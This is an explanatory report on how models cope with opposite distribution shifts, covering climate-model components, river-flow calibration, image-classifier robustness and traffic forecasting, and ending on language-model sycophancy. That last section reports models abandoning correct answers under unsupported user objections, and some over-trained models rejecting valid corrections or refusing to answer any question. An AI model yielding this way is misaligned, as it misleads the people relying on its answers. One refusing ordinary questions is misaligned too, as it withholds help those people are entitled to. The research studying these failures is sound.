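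The size of the failure depends on the set-up. The warming was large, and the planet lacked seasons and anything like El Niño, which would have given the control forest some warmer examples to learn from. The forest might do better with less warming or on a more variable planet. O'Gorman and Dwyer still expect such a component to do badly whenever it has to extrapolate, which could happen even during an unusually warm year.

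### A neural network that failed at the poles

A model component trained in a warm climate doesn't always work in a cooler one. Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, used a neural network to imitate a detailed cloud model and the calculation of radiation. Their simulated planet was also covered by ocean, and they warmed its climate by raising the sea surface temperature by up to 4 K.

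The network trained on the reference climate could not cope with 4 K of warming. The tropical rain belt blurred, unrealistic heating patterns developed near the surface, and the simulated temperatures had large errors. The same network had coped well when some areas of sea were up to 3 K warmer than in training and others were cooler, with temperature errors of less than 1 K in the lower atmosphere. A moderate regional change seems to have been much easier to handle than a larger warming of the whole planet.

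A second network, trained only on the 4 K warmer climate, produced realistic heating and temperatures at the equator of the reference climate. It failed at the poles, where the air was colder than anything in its training data.

The warm forest had also predicted poorly near the poles, but this had little effect on the results. One likely reason for the difference is that the forest calculated only convection, while Rasp and colleagues' network also calculated radiation, which still matters in cold air with few storms. Another is that a forest's predictions are averages of training outputs, whereas a neural network can produce extreme values when its inputs are unfamiliar. Neither study tested these explanations.

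Both groups also trained a component on the two climates together, without using more data in total. The forest trained this way worked in both climates. Rasp and colleagues' network, trained on half a year from each extreme, worked at both extremes and at the levels of warming in between, which it hadn't been trained on. Including warm data therefore fixed the failure in the warm climate without noticeably hurting performance in the cooler one, so these experiments didn't show the trade-off seen with noise and fog.

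### Inputs that stay comparable across climates

Training on a warmer climate requires a trustworthy simulation of one, and nobody can check that simulation against observations. An alternative is to describe the air using variables that change less as the climate warms.

Humidity is the simplest example. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cool air. At sea level, a kilogram of air at 80% relative humidity contains about 18 grams of vapour at 300 K and about 23 grams at 304 K. A model that takes the number of grams as its input will receive values in a warmer climate that were not in its training data. If its input is relative humidity, the share of the maximum vapour that the air could hold, most values will be similar to those in the training data.

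Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation*, compared absolute and relative humidity as inputs in a model with continents. They trained networks on the present climate and ran them in simulations where the sea surface was 4 K warmer. With absolute humidity, the typical error in average rainfall was 0.65 mm per day in the present climate and 0.98 in the warmer one. With relative humidity, the error in the warmer climate was 0.85. If the two networks are equally accurate in the present climate, as they were on saved data, relative humidity removed about 40% of the added error. However, errors in sunlight at the top of the atmosphere were larger with relative humidity.

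Germain and colleagues also trained a network that used relative humidity on the warmer climate. It performed about equally well in both climates, and it was more accurate in the present climate than the present-trained network was in the warmer one. The warmer climate was slightly harder even for the network trained on it, but that explains little of the gap between the two networks. This finding agrees with O'Gorman and Dwyer's and shows that their result isn't limited to planets without land.

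The network did not have the polar failure that Rasp and colleagues saw. Like the forest, it replaced only a convection scheme and left radiation to the usual formulas. It also had a separate part that determined whether deep convection was happening and set the output to exactly zero if it wasn't. In the present climate, this part removed false convection at high latitudes, so it may also have helped the warm-trained network in cold air.

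Relative humidity was a human choice. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, instead trained a network to find inputs that stay comparable. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each of 30 heights into three new numbers. It processes columns from both the control climate and one that is 4 K warmer.
2. A decoder tries to reconstruct the original values, which discourages the encoder from throwing away useful information.
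3. A penalty on the Wasserstein distance, described in the section on theory, pushes two of the three numbers to have the same distribution in both climates. The third can hold information that differs between them.
4. A predictor learns to estimate convection and related processes from the two matched numbers, using correct answers from the control climate only.

The method therefore needs to know what the air in a warmer climate looks like, but not what convection does there. Liu and O'Gorman compared it with two networks that learned only from the control climate. These are average R² scores on saved data:

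| Inputs | Control climate | 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and a measure of buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Comparable inputs recovered much of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy in the control climate. CERA's accuracy still fell by 0.22, and was particularly low in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere. The hand-chosen inputs also gave more consistent results when Liu and O'Gorman repeated the training with different random starting points.

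The penalty treats the two climates alike, so the same method could in principle transfer a component from a warm climate to a cool one. Liu and O'Gorman tested it only from cool to warm, and haven't yet run it inside a climate model. None of these studies covers learned weather and climate models that replace the whole simulation. These models must also learn how air moves, so swapping the two climates might affect them differently.

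### Testing river-flow models on wet and dry years

Hydrologists have worried for much longer about whether models cope with opposite climates. A rainfall-runoff model estimates a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment, the land that drains into it. The model represents soil and groundwater as a few stores that fill and empty, and its parameters control how fast they do so. Hydrologists calibrate the model by adjusting the parameters until the calculated flow matches past measurements.

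The usual check, called a split-sample test, is to calibrate a model on some years and test it on others. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, argued that a test should match the model's intended use as closely as possible, and organised existing techniques into a series of increasingly difficult tests. One of these, the differential split-sample test, uses two periods with deliberately different climates. Hydrologists calibrate a model on wet years and test it on dry ones if it is meant for a drier future, and do the reverse if it is meant for a wetter one. Klemeš considered success in testing necessary, but even complete success insufficient, to show that a model is adequate.

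Failure doesn't rule a model out completely either, because another combination of parameters might have worked in both periods. Many combinations may fit the wet years almost equally well, and calibration picks one of them.

Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, ran a much larger version of this test on 216 catchments in southeast Australia, where rainfall varies a lot from decade to decade. They used three models with four to seven adjustable parameters. They calibrated each model on every ten-year period in the record, instead of just one wet and one dry period, and tested each calibration on all the ten-year periods that didn't overlap with it. Most catchments had 156 such tests.

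They measured the cost of each transfer as

(error of the transferred model / error of a model calibrated on the test period) − 1.

If a transferred model has an error of 1.3 and a model calibrated on the same test period has an error of 1.0, the cost is 30%. As the previous section recommended, this compares two models on the same test. It favours the locally calibrated model a little, because that model is tested on the same years that it was fitted to. Transfers between periods with similar rainfall show how large this effect is. The typical costs were:

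| Model | Similar rainfall | Calibration period 15% wetter than test period |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 20% | 30% |

Going from dry to wet also increased the error, but by less. Changes in average temperature had no similar effect, probably because water is scarce in this region and runoff depends mostly on rainfall.

Models calibrated on wetter years than they were tested on predicted too much runoff, and models calibrated on drier years predicted too little. When average rainfall differed by 10% to 20% between the two periods, predictions of total runoff were typically off by about 20%. A water manager who used a model calibrated on wet years to plan for a drier future would therefore tend to expect too much water.

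### Why wet to dry was harder

Unlike the training data for the control forest in the warm tropics, the data used to calibrate a model on wet years include some of the conditions it will later be used in, because a wet decade contains plenty of dry weeks. But they may not include the effect of several dry years in a row, such as a gradual fall in groundwater. Coron and colleagues suggest that different processes may control runoff in wet and dry periods. In that case the relationship between rain and river flow would change, which would be a concept shift that more data from wet years would not reveal.

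Part of the asymmetry could arise because the same error is a larger percentage of a smaller flow. Only about 15% of the rain in these catchments becomes runoff, so a small error in estimating evaporation or groundwater can be large relative to the river's flow. Suppose a model overestimates runoff by 20 mm a year. If the true figure is 160 mm in wet years and 80 mm in dry ones, the error is 12.5% of the flow in wet years and 25% in dry years. Coron and colleagues used an error measure that includes a percentage of this kind.

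In most of the catchments, the 1980s were wet and the last years of the record were dry, so transferring a model from wet to dry conditions usually meant transferring it forward in time. Changes in land use or measurement could also have made some of those transfers look worse.

The catchments also differed greatly. On the Rose River, the accuracy lost in a transfer hardly depended on rainfall, and calibrating on wetter or drier years gave similar predictions. On Pranjip Creek, calibrating on wetter years gave much higher predictions than calibrating on drier ones. So catchments where transfer is safe in one direction may tend to be safe in the other too. But Coron and colleagues chose these two rivers to illustrate a contrast. They also couldn't find a characteristic that explained how sensitive a catchment would be, although the worst cases tended to have low runoff.

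### Do other regions show the same pattern?

Transfer to drier conditions is often harder, but there is little evidence that this is a general rule. Coron and colleagues cite an earlier study of 61 catchments that also found this transfer particularly difficult, but those catchments were in Australia, like their own. They also report that a study of 273 Austrian catchments found a similar link between a change in climate and over- or underestimated runoff. This suggests that the direction of the error is not specific to dry places, but it doesn't establish that models in Austria do worse when moved from wet to dry conditions than the reverse.

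In France, a change of climate seems to have reduced accuracy very little. *Crash tests for hydrological models* (Andréassian, 2009) reports results for GR4J, one of the three models in the Australian study, on 600 catchments. The score was Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency calculated on the square roots of the flows, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average flow. The typical score was 0.80 in an ordinary split-sample test and 0.79 when the two periods had contrasting climates. It fell to 0.55 when the model used parameters from neighbouring catchments.

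The same model was sensitive to climate in southeast Australia but apparently robust in France. The French test may have been milder because decades there differ less from one another. The French scores also combine transfers in both directions, so a small average loss could hide a difference between the two directions.

### Neural networks in dry and wet years

Many hydrologists now use neural networks trained on hundreds of rivers at once. In *EvoBench*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight of these networks with two more traditional models on rivers in the United States. They trained the networks on data from 1986 to 2010, tested all ten models on data from 2011 to 2022, and scored dry, normal and wet years separately. Every model did worse in dry years than in wet ones. A small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) had the largest gap, with an efficiency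 of 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet years.

The training data included both wet and dry years, so this result doesn't come from swapping the training and test conditions. It shows only that dry years are a harder test on this measure, which may itself penalise them. Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow. A squared error of 1 gives a score of 0.75 when the variance is 4, but only 0.5 if the river varies less in dry years and the variance falls to 2. Coron and colleagues avoided comparing efficiencies between periods for this reason.

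The results for individual days are better evidence of whether models that do well at one extreme also do well at the other. An LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, had the best score for low flows. But on the days with the highest flows it predicted about 32% too little water, while the National Water Model, a physical model run by the US government, predicted 13% too little. The Transformer did very badly on low flows but had the smallest flood error of any network. Across all ten models, the correlation between the low-flow and flood rankings is about 0.54. Models that rank higher on one tend to rank higher on the other, with some large exceptions, but ten models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

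In dry regions, the LSTM predicted over three times too much water when rivers were low and about 30% too little at their peaks. Errors like these partly cancel in the total, so a single average score can make the model look acceptable even though it is wrong about both droughts and floods.

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods*, give a possible reason why a model that is accurate at one extreme may not be accurate at the other. They measured how strongly a related network's predictions depended on fixed properties of each catchment, across 531 US catchments. Average yearly rainfall and dryness mattered most when flow was in its lowest 5%, and catchment size mattered most when flow was in its highest 5%. A network could therefore learn one set of relationships well and the other badly. They describe the work as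 a proof of concept, and it measures the network's sensitivity to these properties, not its accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also tried to improve the LSTM's poor performance in dry and snowy catchments. Giving low-flow days three times more weight in training didn't help. Training it on dry and snowy catchments three times as often raised its efficiency from 0.38 to 0.47 in dry ones and from 0.09 to 0.28 in snowy ones. Its overall score stayed at 0.67, but they didn't report a separate score for the wettest catchments, where a loss would be most informative.

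### Protecting against floods and droughts

In river management, too, a measure against floods can raise the risk from drought, and the reverse. Suppose a reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water. If its operator stores 80 million for a drought, there is room for only 20 million of floodwater. Storing 50 million instead makes room for 30 million more floodwater but leaves 30 million less for a dry year. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as letting floodwater soak into the ground, where people can pump it up later.

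The operator faces this trade-off because of the size of the reservoir, and she would face it even if her river-flow model were equally accurate in wet and dry years. A better forecast could help her decide when to release water, but the trade-off is not evidence about whether a model that predicts floods well will predict droughts badly.

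## Do models that do better under one shift also do better under the opposite one?

Models that do better under one shift usually do better under the opposite one too, but mostly because some models are better at the task overall. When researchers control for overall skill, the remaining relationship can be positive, negative or too weak to be useful. Whether it is positive or negative seems to depend on whether the opposite shifts change a feature's value in every input or change how the feature relates to the label. Few studies test opposite shifts directly. Most of the evidence compares a single shift with familiar data, or compares two shifts that differ but aren't opposites.

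### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. For each pair of familiar and shifted datasets, they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the familiar data. The points often fell close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on foggy images, the line accounted for 99% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.990), and for images with changed brightness it accounted for 94%. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data only moved it along the line.

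The lines are straightest when accuracy is plotted on the probit scale, which turns an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose a line on this scale goes through 0 with a slope of 0.7. A model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data then gets 75.8% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets 91.9%. The first model loses 8.3 points and the second loses 5.8, but both do exactly as well as the line predicts.

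Taori and colleagues therefore proposed measuring effective robustness, how far a model's accuracy on shifted data lies above the line. Both of these models have an effective robustness of zero. A third model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data and 80% on shifted data would have an effective robustness of 4.2 points.

The linear fit was much weaker for random noise, with an R² of 0.44. If the same models had produced both sets of results, and both lines slope upwards, the correlation between fog scores and noise scores would have to be between about 0.58 and 0.74. Models that do better in fog would then tend to do better under noise too, even though training a network on noise can make it worse in fog.

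### Removing general skill

Four invented models show how general skill can hide a conflict between robustness to shift A and robustness to shift B. Each model's score under shift A is its score on familiar data minus 10, with 2 points then added or subtracted. Its score under shift B is its score on familiar data minus 15, with the 2-point adjustment reversed.

| Model | Familiar | Shift A | Shift B | A compared with the line | B compared with the line |
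|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 52 | 43 | +2 | −2 |
| Second | 70 | 58 | 57 | −2 | +2 |
| Third | 80 | 68 | 67 | −2 | +2 |
| Fourth | 90 | 82 | 73 | +2 | −2 |

The scores under A and B have a correlation of 0.94, but the last two columns have a correlation of −1, so every model that does unusually well under A does unusually badly under B. The raw correlation is high because familiar scores range over 30 points, while the conflict between A and B moves each score by only 2. If all four models had a familiar score of 80, their raw scores under A and B would be perfectly negatively correlated.

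A high correlation between scores on two shifted tests may result more from the choice of models than from the shifts, because a leaderboard that mixes weak and strong models will nearly always show one. A model's score under shift A is useful for predicting its score under shift B only if it improves on a prediction from its score on familiar data.

Boglioni and colleagues applied this correction to two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it repeatedly during training on seven shifted datasets. After removing the effect of accuracy on familiar data, they found positive correlations between some pairs of datasets and negative correlations between others. The sign for a given pair could differ between models, and larger models didn't show a more consistent pattern. These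 correlations compare stages of a training run rather than finished models, and the seven datasets don't represent opposite shifts. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model has a general robustness separate from its skill.

### When a feature's link to the label reverses

The clearest way to get a negative relationship is to reverse a spurious correlation. Suppose models classify objects by shape, which gives the right answer 75% of the time, or by colour, which gives the right answer 90% of the time in the training data. In one shifted test, colour is right 80% of the time. In another, the link has reversed and colour is right only 10% of the time. Models differ in how often they go by colour:

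| Images judged by colour | Colour right 90% (familiar) | Colour right 80% | Colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 20% | 78 | 76 | 62 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| All | 90 | 80 | 10 |

Models that rely more on colour do better in the first two columns and worse in the last. Anyone who tested only the 80% condition would pick the model that does worst when the link reverses.

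*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used groups of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label was +90%, +80% or −90%. Standard methods kept high accuracy on the two positive groups and did poorly on the reversed one. Adding a group with a −80% link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, presumably because colour was then no longer a reliable guide to the label during training.

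Differences in skill can outweigh this effect. If every invented model uses colour for 20% of images, raising a model's accuracy on shape from 60% to 80% raises its familiar score from 66 to 82 and its score under the reversed link from 50 to 66. The line slopes upwards if the models differ mainly in how well they recognise shape, and downwards if they differ mainly in how much they use colour.

Miller and colleagues' theoretical model can be used to work out what happens to effective robustness when a shift of this kind is reversed. The two classes are clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. The shift moves the centres to αμ + βΔ and −(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a direction, and changes the spread to γσ. For a linear classifier with weights w of length 1,

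probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (w·Δ).

The first term is the straight line. With many features and a random Δ, w and Δ are almost at right angles, so the second term is close to zero and every model lies near the line. The second term matters when Δ is a direction that the models use, such as colour. Replacing Δ with −Δ reverses the second term's sign, so a model that is above the line under one shift is the same distance below it under the other. Effective robustness to the two shifts, measured on the probit scale, then has a correlation of −1, even if the raw accuracies rise together.

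### Downward lines in real data

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether this happens outside constructed examples. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, a 2023 conference paper by Teney, Lin and colleagues, describes a large study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) that found several patterns, but none in which accuracy on one dataset fell as accuracy on the other rose. Among models trained on clip art, accuracy on clip art and accuracy on sketches rose together. Models with similar accuracy on sketches varied widely on photographs. No model trained on infographics did well on quick drawings, and results from two wildlife cameras showed no clear trend.

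Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed downward lines because of how they chose their models. They used Camelyon17, a dataset that tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital they haven't seen. Miller and colleagues had already found no clear line there, since models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the new one. Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new hospital.

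The pattern was much clearer in a second group of models, trained with a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features. As their accuracy on familiar data increased, their accuracy on the new hospital first rose and then fell. But pooling all ten ordinary networks and keeping only the final stage of training made the downward trends disappear, and the dots formed a vertical stripe, as in Wenzel and colleagues' study.

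In four of five further datasets, Teney and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. One of the four reverses the link between types of bird and their backgrounds, and another contains scientific abstracts from different periods. They don't estimate how common such cases are, and many of the points they plot are stages of a single training run. Their advice on choosing models is still sound, because a team that discards every model without top accuracy on familiar data can't discover that one of them would have done best on the shifted data.

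### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Errors in the training labels can also make the line slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the type of building or land use had a spurious link to the region. With correct labels, accuracy on familiar and shifted images rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained models to fit every label, including the wrong ones, accuracy on shifted images fell as accuracy on familiar images rose. Models that did not fit every label still had an upward line, but the relationship was weaker.

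To fit a wrong label, a model must use details unrelated to the true class. Each detail does little harm on familiar data, but a shift can move many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 200 irrelevant features, and a shift lowers each feature by 0.2. Every score falls by 4, which changes the predicted label of any positive item with a margin below 4. With only 20 such features, scores would fall by 0.4. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, more training data made the problem worse when labels were noisy, because it added more wrong labels to memorise.

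As discussed in the theory section, a shift and its opposite cause the same total error if the classes are equally common and have the same spread of margins. Models that depend heavily on irrelevant features do badly under both shifts, while models that ignore them do well. Accuracy on familiar data is then a misleading guide to accuracy under either shift, but accuracy under one shift predicts accuracy under the other well. This follows from the linear case, not from the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, who didn't test opposite shifts.

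This is the reverse of what happened with colour. Across models, effective robustness to a shift and to its opposite should tend to be positively correlated if the shift moves a feature in the same way for all inputs, but should be negatively correlated if it strengthens or weakens the feature's link to the label.

### New kinds of input and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide shifts in a similar way. A diversity shift brings in features that only one of the two datasets contains, such as sketches when all the training images are photographs. In a correlation shift, both datasets contain the feature but its link to the label differs. If p(z) and q(z) are how often a feature value z occurs in training and in testing, the sizes of the two shifts are

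diversity = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values found in only one dataset

correlation = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values found in both, where the inner sum covers every label y.

For continuous features, the outer sums become integrals. Suppose there are two equally common colours and two labels. If the share of cases in which colour predicts the label correctly falls from 90% to 80%, the correlation shift is 0.1. If it falls from 90% to 10%, the correlation shift is 0.8. The diversity shift is zero in both cases. Both measures, like the Wasserstein distance, stay the same if the two distributions are swapped.

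Ye and colleagues tested ordinary training and 15 methods meant to improve generalisation. Four of their datasets had mainly diversity shift and three had mainly correlation shift. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups. On the datasets with diversity shift, only three methods ranked higher overall than ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation, which researchers had introduced together with the coloured digits, ranked slightly lower than ordinary training on these datasets.

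The comparison covers training methods rather than finished models, and the two types of shift aren't opposites in any of this report's senses. The gaps were also small: ordinary training averaged 70.5% on the diversity datasets and the best method 71.1%. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat success on new kinds of image as evidence that a method will cope with a reversed correlation. Researchers still distinguish between the two types of shift, as in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of a family of additive models.

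### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Another way to remove the effect of general skill is to compare models that are equally accurate on familiar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary test data doesn't cover. Equally accurate models performed differently on these tests in applications including medical imaging, language and health records.

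A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that are equally accurate on familiar data. The training data don't settle which features a model should use, so that depends on chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found this when comparing 100 separately trained copies of one language model. The copies scored alike on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts based on word order and word overlap.

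D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases where using a bad feature helps a model do better on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. Every copy of the model is likely to learn to use the ink, and comparing the copies wouldn't reveal a fault they all share.

Accuracy on familiar data doesn't help a team choose among such copies, and one stress test may not be able to replace another. Training doesn't determine how much each copy relies on certain features, and two tests should agree if they depend on the same one of these features in the same way. A copy that relies on colour would do badly in any test where colour is misleading, but well in a test where colour is more reliable than usual.

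### Newer tests on larger collections of models

An upward trend across all the shifted images can also include groups of images where the trend is downward. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted images had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for the subset of shifted images with the lowest correlation and found one with 55,000 images and a correlation of −0.60.

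The whole set of images can have an upward line even when more than three quarters of the images have a downward one, because accuracy can rise enough on the rest to outweigh the fall. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 66% on three quarters of the images between the weakest model and the strongest, and rises from 40% to 90% on the rest, overall accuracy rises from 62.5% to 72%.

Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images in order to reverse the line, but they calculated the final correlation with models that had played no part in the selection. The result also held in a check where those models had entirely different designs from the ones used to select the images. Randomly chosen images kept the upward line, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The selection had limited success in a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches,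 where the largest subset with a clear downward line was only 6% of the shifted images. The results are good evidence that the conflict exists, but nobody knows whether a hospital would ever receive a group of patients like the selected one.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a benchmark can't properly test whether models rely on spurious correlations if accuracy on shifted data rises strongly with accuracy on familiar data. In a proper test, the models that rely most on those correlations would have high accuracy on familiar data and low accuracy on shifted data. By this argument, the upward trend is common partly because researchers have built so few tests in which a harmful correlation changes.

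Large pretrained models are difficult to compare because it is unclear which data is familiar to them. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line, but pretrained models tested without fine-tuning fell on a different one. On wildlife photographs, even the fine-tuned models had their own line. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, without further training, on the subsets the team had selected. The downward lines disappeared, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models hadn't been trained specifically on either set of images, or may have seen both during pretraining.

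*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data also fail on datasets whose groups have a strong spurious link to the label. The methods worked much better on groups without such a link, where the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings was between 0.64 and 0.79.

Changing how a model is trained can create a trade-off in large models too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning two vision-language models on more kinds of misleading image raised their accuracy on new kinds but lowered it on ordinary images. The misleading images replaced ordinary ones in the training set, so some of the loss may come from having fewer ordinary examples.

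### Forecasting how traffic will move

Driving software has to forecast where nearby road users will go. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested four forecasting models under three shifts, each made by splitting about 45,000 recorded scenes differently. The first held out scenes with many background road users and removed those road users for the test, which shouldn't affect a good forecast. The second held out the riskiest scenes, and the third held out unusual road layouts, mostly long straight roads.

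Each model received two scores, quality and stability. Quality is the error of a simple baseline divided by the model's error. Stability is the model's error when scenes are split at random, divided by its error when they are split to create a shift. Higher is better for both, and each score averages several error measures over familiar and held-out scenes.

| Model | Quality, average | Stability, background removed | Stability, riskier scenes | Stability, unusual roads |
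|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The models' quality rankings were fairly consistent across shifts. Wayformer ranked first under two shifts and second under the third, and SceneTransformer was always last. Stability rankings were much less consistent, with Wayformer the most stable model in risky scenes and the least stable on unusual roads. When Navarro and colleagues included the baseline, which had the lowest quality and the highest stability, the average rankings for quality and stability were almost the reverse of each other.

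However, Wayformer's low stability score on unusual roads comes partly from how the score is calculated. In that split, its main error was already 15% higher than normal on familiar kinds of road. It rose by only another 8% on unusual ones, compared with 7% for MTR and 29% for AutoBot. If robustness means how much performance a model keeps on unfamiliar data, Wayformer was one of the two most robust models in that split.

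Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Each split also holds out only one end of its axis. For example, they never trained a model on risky scenes and tested it on calm ones, so the benchmark can't show whether the models that perform best when scenes get riskier also perform best when scenes get calmer.

### Choosing a model with only one score

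The carmaker has dusk scores but no glare scores, and how well it can predict one from the other depends on how much its candidate classifiers differ in midday accuracy. If midday accuracy runs from 60% to 95%, the best classifiers at dusk will probably also be among the best in glare, but the midday scores might have identified them just as well. If the candidates all score between 94% and 95% at midday, they differ little in general skill, and the dusk ranking could match the glare ranking, be unrelated to it, or be the reverse of it.

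How models compare under one shift most reliably predicts how they compare under the opposite one when the shifts leave the links between features and labels unchanged, as fog and brightness do. The prediction is least reliable when a link reverses or when models have memorised wrong labels. The carmaker often won't know which case applies, but it can look for evidence by training several copies of one classifier from different random starting points and testing them all at dusk. If copies with equal midday accuracy get very different dusk scores, something other than general skill is causing the difference, and only a test in glare will show whether it helps or hurts there.

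## Does a language model that resists misleading pressure still accept valid corrections?

Training a language model only to resist misleading pressure often makes it reject valid corrections too. This happened in several experiments that taught models to keep their answers when a user objected. Training on both misleading objections and valid corrections avoids much of the problem, and the conflict between resisting and accepting seems to weaken when a model can write out its reasoning before it answers again.

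### Two reasons to change an answer

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short dialogue for each behaviour. In the first, a user asks what Brendan Canty does for a living, and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. The user doubts this without giving a reason, and the model switches to "poet". Giving up a correct answer because a user objects without evidence is called unsupported yielding. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy.

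In the second dialogue, a user asks who composed Violin Concerto No. 1, and the model answers Tchaikovsky. The user then supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto of that name, and the model changes its answer to Bruch. This is warranted updating, which means replacing a wrong answer after receiving good evidence or a valid correction. (The question is ambiguous, since many composers wrote a first violin concerto, but the note makes clear which one the user means.)

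Misleading pressure and valid corrections are opposite shifts because the model should keep its answer after the first and change it after the second. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on the test with misleading pressure and zero on the test with valid corrections. An overly invariant image classifier fails in a similar way, by keeping its label when the image has changed enough to need a new one. Similarly, a model that refuses every request does well on harmful requests but badly on harmless ones.

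Most sycophancy tests measure whether a model resists misleading pressure, but not whether it accepts valid corrections. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" changes, from right to wrong, from "progressive" ones, from wrong to right, and concentrates on the regressive kind. These labels depend on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the model had a good reason to change it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a change is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it. By this standard, a change can be warranted even when credible evidence leads the model to a wrong answer. The difference matters because some experiments count a correct hint as a valid correction even when it comes with no evidence.

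### Training in one direction and in both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn the models generated several alternative replies, so each conversation branched. The researchers scored each reply by how many right answers it and its later branches contained, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message.

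Some of these pairs reward holding on to a right answer, and others reward giving up a wrong one. The researchers trained models on only the first kind, on only the second kind, or on equal numbers of both. In half of the test dialogues, someone argued for a wrong answer against the model's right one. In the other half, someone argued for a right answer against the model's wrong one. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on the first half, then on the second:

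| Extra training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 / 65.6 | 27.1 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 |
| Resist only | 64.7 / 22.4 | 54.7 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 13.7 |
| Accept only | 20.9 / 62.6 | 27.6 / 57.4 | 41.7 / 66.2 |
| Both | 53.0 / 59.2 | 61.7 / 60.2 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

Acceptance of right answers fell by 40 to 48 points in models trained only to resist misleading pressure. The reverse trade-off was clear only in the largest model, whose acceptance rose by 5 points and resistance fell by 13 when it was trained only to accept corrections. The same training didn't raise acceptance in the two smaller models. When the largest model was trained only to resist, its resistance fell slightly, probably because some of the training runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions.

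Balanced training improved both resistance to misleading pressure and acceptance of valid corrections in the two Llama models, although the smaller one's acceptance rose by only 1 point. Mistral's acceptance fell by 6 points, but its resistance more than doubled.

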